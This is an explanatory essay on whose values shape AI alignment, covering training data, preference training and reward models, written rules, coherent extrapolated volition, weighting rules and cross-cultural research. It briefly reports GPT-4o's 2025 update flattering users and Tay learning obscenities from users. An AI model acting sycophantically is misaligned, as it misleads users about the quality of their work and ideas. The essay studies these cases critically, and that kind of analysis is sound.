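# Whose Values Are Represented in AI Alignment and Value-Aggregation Projects

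## How do anyone's values get into an AI system?

AI alignment is the work of training and instructing an AI system to behave in ways that some group of people want or judge to be right. That group may be the company that built the system, its customers, a panel of paid workers or, in the most ambitious versions of the goal, humanity. The people in the group will disagree about some things, so the developer needs value aggregation, a way of combining many people's preferences or judgements into one standard for the system's behaviour.

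*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) split alignment into a technical part (how to make a system reliably follow a given set of values) and a normative part (which values to give it). Gabriel doubted that engineers could finish the technical part first and then add any values they liked, because the training method may favour some values over others. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical score, fits moral theories based on maximising something, such as total happiness, more easily than theories based on rights that nobody may override.

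Most of the evidence on whose values a system follows concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People's values enter a language model through the text it first learns from, the preference data that labellers and users supply, the written rules its developer adopts, and the changes the developer makes after seeing how people react.

### The first training text

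A language model first learns to predict how text continues by training on an enormous collection of it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the collection for Claude Opus 5, one of the company's models, at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It includes public web archives, pages gathered by Anthropic's own crawler, licensed datasets, physical texts the company acquired, and text written by other AI models. Nobody asks the writers what they think an AI system should do, but the model still picks up their opinions, because learning to continue arguments about immigration involves learning how such arguments usually go.

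It matters who writes the text that models are trained on. The largest public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that it leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and 6.0% were in Spanish, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures count websites, so they are only a rough guide to the text a model is trained on. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a more direct measure, an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America averaged less than 0.2%.

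Developers then filter what they have collected, removing duplicates, hate-speech forums and pornography. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that deciding what counts as good text is already a value judgement, and that many of the people whose writing fills these collections do not know they are contributing.

### Example answers and comparisons

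A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage can substantially change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration at many points during training, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it hardly became more neutral, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The model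 trained on WildChat probably learned to be neutral from the answers in that dataset, which came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model that tended to avoid taking sides.

Next comes preference training. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller, a person paid to rate responses, picks the better one. Repeated many thousands of times, these picks make up the preference data. The developer then fits a reward model to them. This is a second model that gives every response a number, r, chosen so that the numbers predict the labellers' picks as well as possible. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

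P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp(r) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will pick A 73% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

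In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it was before this step. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but still use the Bradley-Terry formula.

The formula has a single r for everybody, so each response gets one score regardless of who judged it. These scores cannot distinguish a settled disagreement between two groups from near-indifference shared by everyone. Suppose 100 labellers compare A and B, and 60 firmly prefer A while 40 just as firmly prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.41. It would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each picked A six times out of ten.

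Training for a high score can then shrink the minority view's share further. In the standard set-up, the finished model's odds of giving A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the two responses were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, a 60–40 split among the labellers (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, or a 98–2 split in the model's behaviour. With β at 1, the split would stay at 60–40, so the minority view's share depends on a technical setting. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment work often combines people's views in this way, without an explicit rule for counting them.

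Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar exaggeration in their experiments for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and built eleven training sets in which the share of examples giving one group's answers ranged from none to all. On the questions that the training covered, all three models they tested ended up leaning further towards the larger group than the data did. On other questions the models moved in the same direction, but less. The formula can't be the only cause, because supervised fine-tuning alone, which involves no comparisons, also produced the effect. The effect mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering.

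Labellers can only choose between the responses they are shown, which limits their influence on a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on the standard datasets barely changed the stances that fine-tuning had set, because the two responses in each pair usually took much the same stance. With a dataset in which the responses clearly differed, preference training did change the model's views.

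### Written rules and later changes

Developers also write down how a model should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in the constitution, and paid crowd workers help through "preference selection". A developer can combine rules with comparisons by asking human or automated raters which of two responses fits the rules better. In that case, the values belong at least partly to whoever drafted the rules. Ziems and colleagues write that in labelling generally, the worker picks the response, but a project manager or client often decides which values the worker should apply.

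Finally, values can enter a model after people start using it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users embarrassingly, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI explained that one of the changes was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its admission that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI withdrew the update. Users had only rated individual answers, but their clicks roughly added up to a vote for a more flattering assistant.

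Later corrections also start from the values a model learned in earlier training. Liu and colleagues trained models to lean towards one party and then tried to undo it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed answers made the models balanced again. DPO on the same mixture barely reduced the lean, and removing a strong lean required data in which a clear majority of answers came from the opposing party. The people a developer consults first may therefore have more influence than those it consults later, depending on the training method.

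### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that any attempt to base a system's behaviour on the views of a group involves three choices. Designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into a single view (aggregation).

Baum's running example is the self-driving car. A car can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or save energy, which suits nearly everyone else. If it learns its driving style only from the people who ride in it, only they have standing. Measurement is difficult even with a single person. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that asks her how she ought to drive will slow down. Designers could easily build either car and claim that it had found her real view.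 Baum's example for aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Tay in effect counted every message as a vote, so a few persistent users taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Baum thinks one vote per person might have turned out better.

Preference training involves all three choices. The labellers the company hired and the staff who wrote their instructions have standing. Labellers' preferences are measured by having them pick between two responses, and aggregated by fitting a single reward function, r, to all their picks at once.

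Baum mainly argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". A system could hold a vote on who should get a vote, but somebody has to decide who takes part in that first vote, as when men voted to give women the vote. He therefore concludes that the case for basing AI on society's views is weaker than it looks, since designers impose some of their own ethical views whatever they do. He seems right that designers cannot stay neutral, but this is a weaker objection to asking people, because he also grants that asking can reduce how much designers impose.

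### Values, preferences and interests

The designer also has to decide what to measure. Gabriel distinguishes several possible targets, and three matter most here. A preference is a ranking of options, which people may state or reveal through their choices. An interest is what is actually good for a person, whether or not they want it. A value, in his rough definition, concerns what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. For example, a labourer might take a dangerous job because the alternative is no job. She prefers that job to none, but her interest lies in safer work, and she may well believe that nobody should have to face such a choice.

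Preferences are attractive because they leave data behind and economists have long worked with them. Gabriel objects that people sometimes want things that harm them, that they have preferences about how others live (including malicious ones), and that preferences adapt to circumstances. He takes the last point from the economist Amartya Sen, who noted that people with few opportunities may come to want less. A system that learned accurately from deprived people's choices could learn that they are content with very little.

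Interests avoid some of this, and people fairly widely agree that they include health, food, shelter and education. But stealing can be in my interest even when I have no right to steal, and a list of interests doesn't settle whose should give way when they conflict. Gabriel favours values, or principles based on them, because they can cover justice and the claims of animals or future people. But people disagree about values, and someone has to select them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition is too vague to put into practice, and proposes treating values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only means to something else. Researchers could at least ask people about these criteria.

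A labeller's pick does not record the criteria behind it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences alone are a poor substitute for those reasons and values. Two labellers may choose the same response, one because it is kinder and the other because it is shorter, and their picks look identical in the data.

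Researchers routinely substitute preferences for values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated responses, and the number was usually below 100.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The team started from four landmark papers on training AI with human preferences, gathered work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the papers that treated values as a central concern. A sample built this way was bound to lean toward that kind of training. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is not much better than chance when most answers are "no". The exact figures might well change with other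 readers or newer papers, but only a large error would turn 79% into a minority.

The audit also found that 91% of the papers named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. In one of the four starting papers, however, the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wrote that their procedure aligned it to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

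## Who ought to count as a source of values?

OpenAI researchers aligned GPT-3 to their labellers and themselves, who were the people available, and did not claim that these were the right people to ask. Several other groups could claim a say, based on different ideas of what entitles a person to one.

### The candidates

Developers can claim a say because they are responsible for the system. They build it, they can withdraw it, and courts can hold them liable for what it does. They also have no duty to build something they find abhorrent. These facts support a right to refuse to build a system more than a right to decide its values. A surgeon may decline to perform an operation she thinks is wrong, but that doesn't entitle her to choose a different one for the patient.

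Users have a good claim to decide a system's values when its behaviour affects hardly anyone else. Someone who wants blunt comments on her own poems should get them, even if other people dislike bluntness. The claim weakens when the system's behaviour affects other people. When an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications, the employer is the user, but the results also affect the applicants, who may never use the system.

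Citizens of the developer's country live under the laws that govern the company. Gabriel sees some appeal in aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society already endorses, because people then live under standards they have accepted. Americans, for example, have criticised parole-recommendation algorithms for departing from their own justice system's ideas of fairness. But he doubts that national principles are enough, because some societies widely support oppressive practices, decent societies still clash with one another, and advanced AI may cross borders as the internet does. Users abroad also have no vote in the developer's country, as when a Kenyan uses an American chatbot.

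Democratic theorists have a more general rule, the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. It explains why people downwind of a factory can object to its smoke even from across a border. But the rule is circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided. If a company sells hiring software in India, it affects Indian job applicants, but if it stays out, it may not. So nobody can list who should have a say in that choice until the company has decided. The usual solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, which for a general-purpose AI system sold around the world is close to everyone alive.

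Counting all living humans gives nearly the same result without anyone tracing effects, and a faction would find it hard to manipulate the rule in its favour. It still leaves out animals and future people. Gabriel notes that a system following present people's preferences will protect future people only as far as present people care about them, and he expects that concern to weaken for the distant future. Animals and future people can't answer a survey, so a developer can count them only through a written rule or a representative, and living people have to choose which to use.

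### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known argument for starting from all of humanity appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper proposes that a machine far more capable than any person should do what humanity would want under better conditions.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, so a helper should work out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolating Fred's volition. He says the machine should also work out what people would want if they "thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but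 believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his extrapolated volition would not include killing Steve.

"Coherent" means that the machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. In Yudkowsky's first version, the machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings. The machine should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

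Nobody knows how to build this, and the Arbital page advises against trying it with a first advanced AI. Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone are easier to apply elsewhere. He holds that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else" and thinks they are probably wrong about something important. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations may be as horrified by some present custom as we are by slavery. Programmers who write their own principles into a powerful machine could make their mistakes permanent.

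He also argues that the choice should not give people something to fight over. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers about to build a superintelligence who sincerely fear getting it wrong. An outsider could not persuade them to adopt liberal values, but might persuade them to distrust their current opinions and include the whole world. They would want an American atheist in the same position to do the same, and each side can accept a rule it would want its opponents to follow. The Arbital page adds that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out.

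The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and pointed out that "everyone" might or might not include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, the unborn, animals and digital minds. He considered starting with the adults alive when the machine is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to widen the group, but warned that those in the original group might still do better than those outside it. He also considered telling the machine to do what is morally right, which would avoid choosing whose wishes to follow. But there may be no moral truth to find, and if there is one, it might require something that nearly all humans would hate.

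### Does extrapolation settle whom to start from?

If everyone's extrapolated wishes converge, the choice of starting group doesn't matter, and the programmers could extrapolate only their own wishes and get the same answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on who is in the group, so extrapolation doesn't remove the need for someone to choose its members. Including everyone is a sensible precaution because nobody knows in advance whether the wishes would converge.

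Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision" and accepts that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation might lead to different results.

The problem is clearest with animals. The Arbital page gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the starting group. Including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, humanity's extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might also turn out to be strange and terrible. But the page acknowledges that a developer could use the same arguments to leave out the rest of humanity. If including other people is right, the developer's extrapolated wishes will lead to their inclusion, and other people's wishes might be terrible too.

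The page therefore also relies on a political reason. Animals do not sponsor the project, and neither they nor the dead can withdraw support or get angry at being left out. Yet the page includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no more power to object. Its reasons for including them are that ignoring living people seems worse than ignoring dead ones, that they will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that a simple boundary is easier to defend. These are decent reasons, but people supplied them, not the machine, and chose the boundary by weighing fairness against the risk of conflict.

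The choice of whose values to count arises again if the majority turns out to be selfish. Yudkowsky worried that 80% of humanity might, even after extrapolation, vote to exclude the kinder 20% or to permit the torture of artificial minds. He refused to rule out these outcomes with a built-in list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The only check he would allow was a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the result and can stop it but not edit it.

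The later Arbital page describes a more elaborate safeguard. The machine extrapolates everyone's wishes, then those of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. If the extrapolated contributors would reject the result for everyone, the machine tries again without the parts of people that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors would reject that result too, the machine shuts down. The safeguard might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

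I think there is still a case for starting with a broad group. Yudkowsky notes that a collective process can later decide to give each individual a separate say, while a process built around separate individuals has no way to rewrite its own rules. Similarly, a broad group can choose to delegate, but a narrow group that has gained power has little reason to share it.

### Humans are not aligned with one another

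A more basic doubt is whether "what humanity wants" refers to anything. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, argues that an AI system can hardly be aligned with people in general if people aren't aligned with each other. He thinks researchers too often picture either one user or the whole species and skip the groups in between. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. A battlefield AI adviser might serve a lieutenant and the soldiers under her, who all want to survive but differ in their ambitions and appetite for risk. A few thousand civilians nearby would have more to lose than any of them but no access to the system.

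One of several readers who replied argued that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer, and that an AI system could limit itself to those improvements. Miller answered that people disagree even about living longer, since billions regard death as natural and good. That seems too strong as a reply about cancer, because people who accept death in general still usually seek treatment. But it shows that people who agree on a goal can disagree about a more ambitious version of it.

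Another reader would have AI systems obey the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law. Someone else objected that governments follow that law so loosely that a machine enforcing it rigidly would transform society. Others wanted only to rule out the worst outcomes, arguing that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller agreed that few people want that, but noted that some small groups favour human extinction, and that rival nations, companies and religions could do harm with AI systems faithfully aligned to each of them.

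Miller does accept some common ground. He says most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault and assault as worse than theft. His objection therefore counts against any attempt to find one complete set of human values, but it has less force against attempts to find terms on which people who disagree can live together.

### Principles that people could fairly accept

Gabriel takes this second route, arguing that the task is to find fair principles for AI and that finding the true moral theory would not be enough. Even someone who had found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. He borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how free and equal citizens with different religions and philosophies could share a state.

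One of Rawls's answers is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because rights reduce suffering. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. But the most widely accepted rights are protections against harm, which don't guide a system when no harm is at stake. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

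Agreement among published codes of AI ethics is weak evidence of agreement among the people who will live with the technology. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 such documents, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed, however, on what these principles required. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented.

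Rawls's other device is the veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel suggests that people choosing this way would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. In a strong version of this view, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

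The veil doesn't settle the matter, because its users disagree about what people would choose behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the economist John Harsanyi reached a different result with a similar argument. He assumed that people behind the veil would have an equal chance of being anyone and would not mind risk, so they would choose whatever gave the highest average benefit. Suppose one policy gives each person in the richer half of the world 10 units of benefit and each person in the poorer half 2, while another gives them 5 and 4. On Harsanyi's assumptions, people would choose the first policy, which has an average of 6 rather than 4.5, but under a rule that puts the worst-off first, they would choose the second. Which version a developer has in mind therefore matters a lot to people in poorer countries.

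In practice, nobody has been behind a veil of ignorance, so a philosopher or an engineer must work out what people would say there. Gabriel also considers real voting and discussion, which at least let people reject what an expert has concluded on their behalf.

### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in that role, rather than one standard that covers everything. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should respect its user's values, admit uncertainty about what she wants, leave hard personal choices to her, and refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

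They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When a labeller judges which response is more helpful or less harmful, she is usually applying a standard for assistants and may not be reporting her own preferences. Developers who see the task this way have less reason to count every labeller equally on every question. If most labellers fail to notice a kind of insult, counting all labellers equally will train the system to miss it too. Developers could instead give more weight to the people the insult targets, who often know more about its effects. Similarly, copyright holders might get a veto over whether the system copies stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

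The proposal also has a political rationale. An AI that impartially served all of humanity's preferences would go against the incentives of every company able to build one, and would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Having many systems under negotiated limits would depend less on the goodwill of those who build and control them.

The parties may not agree. The paper argues that developers can often use norms that people would have agreed to, and that the parties can run separate systems where a system hardly affects outsiders. Disagreement is dangerous mainly when one party's system harms others. Even then, the paper predicts that people will find it easier to agree on minimum safety rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

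Seeking agreement among stakeholders is more practical than extrapolating humanity's values, but someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. If an American retailer uses an AI system to set deadlines for garment factories in Bangladesh, the factory workers plainly have a stake. But the retailer can buy elsewhere, and the workers may have no other job, so an agreement between them could mostly reflect the retailer's wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require a fair starting position for bargaining but leave open what would make it fair, which is the part of the theory that matters most to people with little power.

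### How much should each person count?

Deciding who has standing leaves open how much weight each of them gets. Harsanyi proved a theorem that shows how little the mathematics settles here. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that everyone shares the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose too that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

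U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how good outcome x is for the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. The theorem requires fixed weights but does not determine what they should be. One person, one vote gives everyone equal weight. Other rules assign weights by country or by how much each person uses or spends on AI systems.

The weight given to poorer countries depends on whether people, countries or economic output are counted. These countries have a little under half of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, and India alone has more than a third of those people. They make up somewhat more than a third of the world's countries and produce less than a tenth of world economic output at market exchange rates.

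Under a usage rule, the weight given to people in poorer countries depends on how much they use AI compared with people elsewhere. If p is their share of the population and r is their use per head relative to everyone else's, their share of the weight is pr / (pr + 1 − p). With p at 0.45, they would have about 29% of the weight if they used AI half as much per head, and about 8% if they used it a tenth as much.

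| Weighting rule | Approximate share for poorer countries | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 45% | People in populous countries |
| One country, one vote | 35–40% | People in very small countries |
| By use | 29% at half the use per head; 8% at a tenth | Heavy users |
| By spending | Under 10%, if AI spending follows national output | Rich customers and companies |

Giving each person an equal vote follows most directly from the idea that people matter equally. Giving each country a vote can protect small cultures from large ones, but it gives each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people more than 100,000 times the weight of an Indian. Weighting people by how much they use AI is a rough guide to who has a stake, and developers who train on users' clicks already do this in effect. But it gives no weight to people who can't afford an internet connection, or to nonusers affected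 by other people's use. Weighting people by how much they spend on AI also excludes everyone on a free plan.

A commenter on Arbital makes the best case for unequal weights. If the aim is to stop people fighting over AI, each party needs enough influence to prefer cooperation. Equal votes would reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and they are the people best able to refuse to cooperate. This is a serious point about what powerful people will accept, but it doesn't show that they deserve more weight. A rule that gives people weight according to their ability to cause trouble also encourages them to become more able to cause it.

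Under simple majority rule, even a group with 45% of the vote loses every time if the other 55% is united. People in poorer countries don't vote as a bloc, but where their needs differ from everyone else's, equal weights alone would not protect them.

### When deprivation lowers what people ask for

Equal weighting also relies on people's answers reflecting what they need. This is doubtful because, as Amartya Sen pointed out, people with few opportunities may learn to want less, a problem known as adaptive preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the problem through the lives of women in India. One of them, Jayamma, had carried bricks at a kiln for decades for less pay than the men and with no chance of promotion, but she did not complain because she saw this as the way things were.

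The same thing could easily distort feedback on an AI system. A woman who lives a day's travel from a clinic may rate a mediocre medical chatbot highly because her alternative is no advice, while a patient in Zurich may rate the same answers poorly because his doctor gives better ones. A company that counts both ratings equally will conclude that the chatbot is failing the Swiss patient and serving the woman well.

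Extrapolation would probably help where low expectations come from missing information, since the woman could learn what good medical advice looks like. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions without the person being any less informed. Someone may know exactly how others live and still have stopped wanting the same for herself.

Nussbaum's own answer was a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, including being healthy, getting an education and having a say in politics. A developer could check a system against such a list regardless of what people said they wanted. But somebody has to write the list, and a well-meaning outsider may use it to overrule the people it is supposed to help.

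Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences argue that outsiders often mistake a strategic choice for lowered aspirations. A woman who keeps quiet about her wages may know that they are unjust and that she would lose her job if she complained. Affluent people's preferences also adapt, to comfort and convenience, so they are no purer a standard. A reasonable policy would treat complaints from deprived people as strong evidence of a need, and their satisfaction as weak evidence that the need has been met. It would still consult them just as often, and would also ask what they would want if more were available.

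### Cruel and illiberal views

Counting everyone means counting people with cruel views, and there may be many of them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people about extreme punishment. Respondents counted as supporters only if they agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

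The exact figures are doubtful. The team removed nearly two-thirds of its approximately 2,980 participants for failing attention checks, admitting to dishonest answers, or giving invalid birth years or numbers that badly failed to add up. Before this filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After it, that minimum fell to 10%. One reader suspected that careless answers remained, especially in the Chinese sample.

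The team replied that random clicking would rarely produce all three answers, and that the headline rates barely changed when they put the excluded people back. The arithmetic supports the first point, because a random clicker would choose "forever", the last of 11 options, only one time in eleven. If half of random clicks also counted as agreement with the hell question, fewer than 5% of random clickers would qualify. People who habitually pick the most extreme option are a bigger worry, because they could pass all three tests. The survey makes it likely that a noticeable minority holds such views, but the country samples were too small to rank countries reliably. If the six samples were equal in size, each had about 180 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points.

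Pakistan, the clearest case of a poorer country among the six, fell in the same range as the United States and the United Kingdom, while wealthy Saudi Arabia fell in the higher one. This pattern doesn't suggest that poorer countries are the problem either.

A bad rule for combining views can let even a tiny minority do great damage. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky describes this problem in a bargaining scheme that Bostrom had proposed, and credits the point to Thomas Cederborg. If the parties fail to agree, the scheme picks one person at random to decide everything. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that the others would all create a heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the 99%, failing to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could demand every resource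 in exchange for not creating hell, and the others would do better to accept. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this random choice as the fallback in bargaining.

It seems better to include cruel people and limit what any view can achieve, for example by protecting basic rights no matter how many people oppose them, than to exclude cruel people altogether. Someone who wants eternal punishment for murderers may still have good views about medical advice or honesty, and has as much at stake as anyone else. Yudkowsky objects to built-in rights because programmers would get some of them wrong, but this objection has less force for systems that people can still correct.

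Reflection might soften some of these views as well. But a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with people who merely want power, who would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. If that is right, extrapolation and negotiation will work worst on fanatics, even though fanatics are the main reason they are needed.

Whoever sets the limits also has to decide which views are dangerous, and may not think to examine their own. Another comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Between 500,000 and a million people died. The commenter argues that danger can also come from confident worldviews whose holders see them as universal and benevolent.

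## Do people in wealthy societies take their own values to be universal?

People who worry about this usually make three claims: that researchers study people in rich countries but write as if they had studied humanity, that people in general overestimate how many others agree with them, and that wealthy people do so more than poor people. The evidence for the claim about researchers is strong. People do project their views onto others, although doing so is often more reasonable than it looks. There is very little evidence that wealth strengthens this tendency, and when the World Bank tested its own well-off staff, they made nearly the opposite mistake.

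### Whom psychologists study

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued in *The Weirdest People in the World?* that psychologists had learned about human nature mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which they labelled WEIRD. They cited the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who had examined leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In the studies he examined, 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. On these figures, a person in one of those countries was about 176 times as likely to appear in a study as a person anywhere else.

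Many of these people were not typical even of their own countries. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples and 80% of the samples from other countries consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Arnett's counts end in 2007, so psychologists may study a wider range of people now.

Narrow samples do harm mainly when researchers generalize beyond the people they studied, and Henrich and colleagues observed that they usually did. In *Nature* and *Science*, researchers often put claims about humans in their titles after testing only Western students. Most psychologists generalized less explicitly. They attributed a bias or a mental process to "people" and reported only the participants' age and gender. Arnett remarked that psychologists would bristle if someone renamed their main journal to say it was about American psychology students.

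Since 73% of the lead authors worked at American universities, many of these researchers probably just studied the students on their own campus. They need not have believed that Americans represent humanity, but readers still came away with a claim about people in general. Most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues read were similarly vague about whose values they referred to.

### The ultimatum game

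Economists mistakenly took the values of their own wealthy societies to be universal in their work on an experiment called the ultimatum game. A researcher gives one player, say, $100 and asks her to offer part of it to a stranger. If she offers $30 and the stranger accepts, he gets $30 and she keeps $70. If he refuses, both get nothing. They play once, anonymously. If both players cared only about money, the stranger would accept any offer above zero, and the first player, expecting this, would offer as little as possible.

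Ultimatum game players in industrialised countries, most of them students, typically offer 40–50% of the money and often reject offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, some researchers were treating these results as evidence of motives that evolution had given everyone.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of ultimatum games that twelve field researchers ran in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, using sums worth a day or two's local wages. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

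| Society | Average offer | Related custom or way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | Families rarely cooperate or trade with other families |
| Hadza (small camps), Tanzania | 27% | Hunters share meat, but often reluctantly and for fear of gossip |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | Families are almost entirely self-sufficient |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | Accepting a gift creates a debt to the giver |
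| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | Hunters leave their catch for the whole camp to share |
| Lamelara, Indonesia | 58% | Crews of a dozen or more hunt whales together |

People also differed in which offers they would refuse. In industrial societies, players reject offers below 20% about half the time. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer out of 21, although more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30%. The Tsimane accepted all 70 offers. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers of more than half nearly as often as low ones, probably because a large gift from a stranger creates an obligation.

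How much a society's people gained from working together and how much they bought and sold in markets jointly accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. A player's wealth relative to her neighbours did not predict her offer. The differences therefore seem to come from how a society organises its economy, and rich and poor people in the same village may well share the same idea of a fair split.

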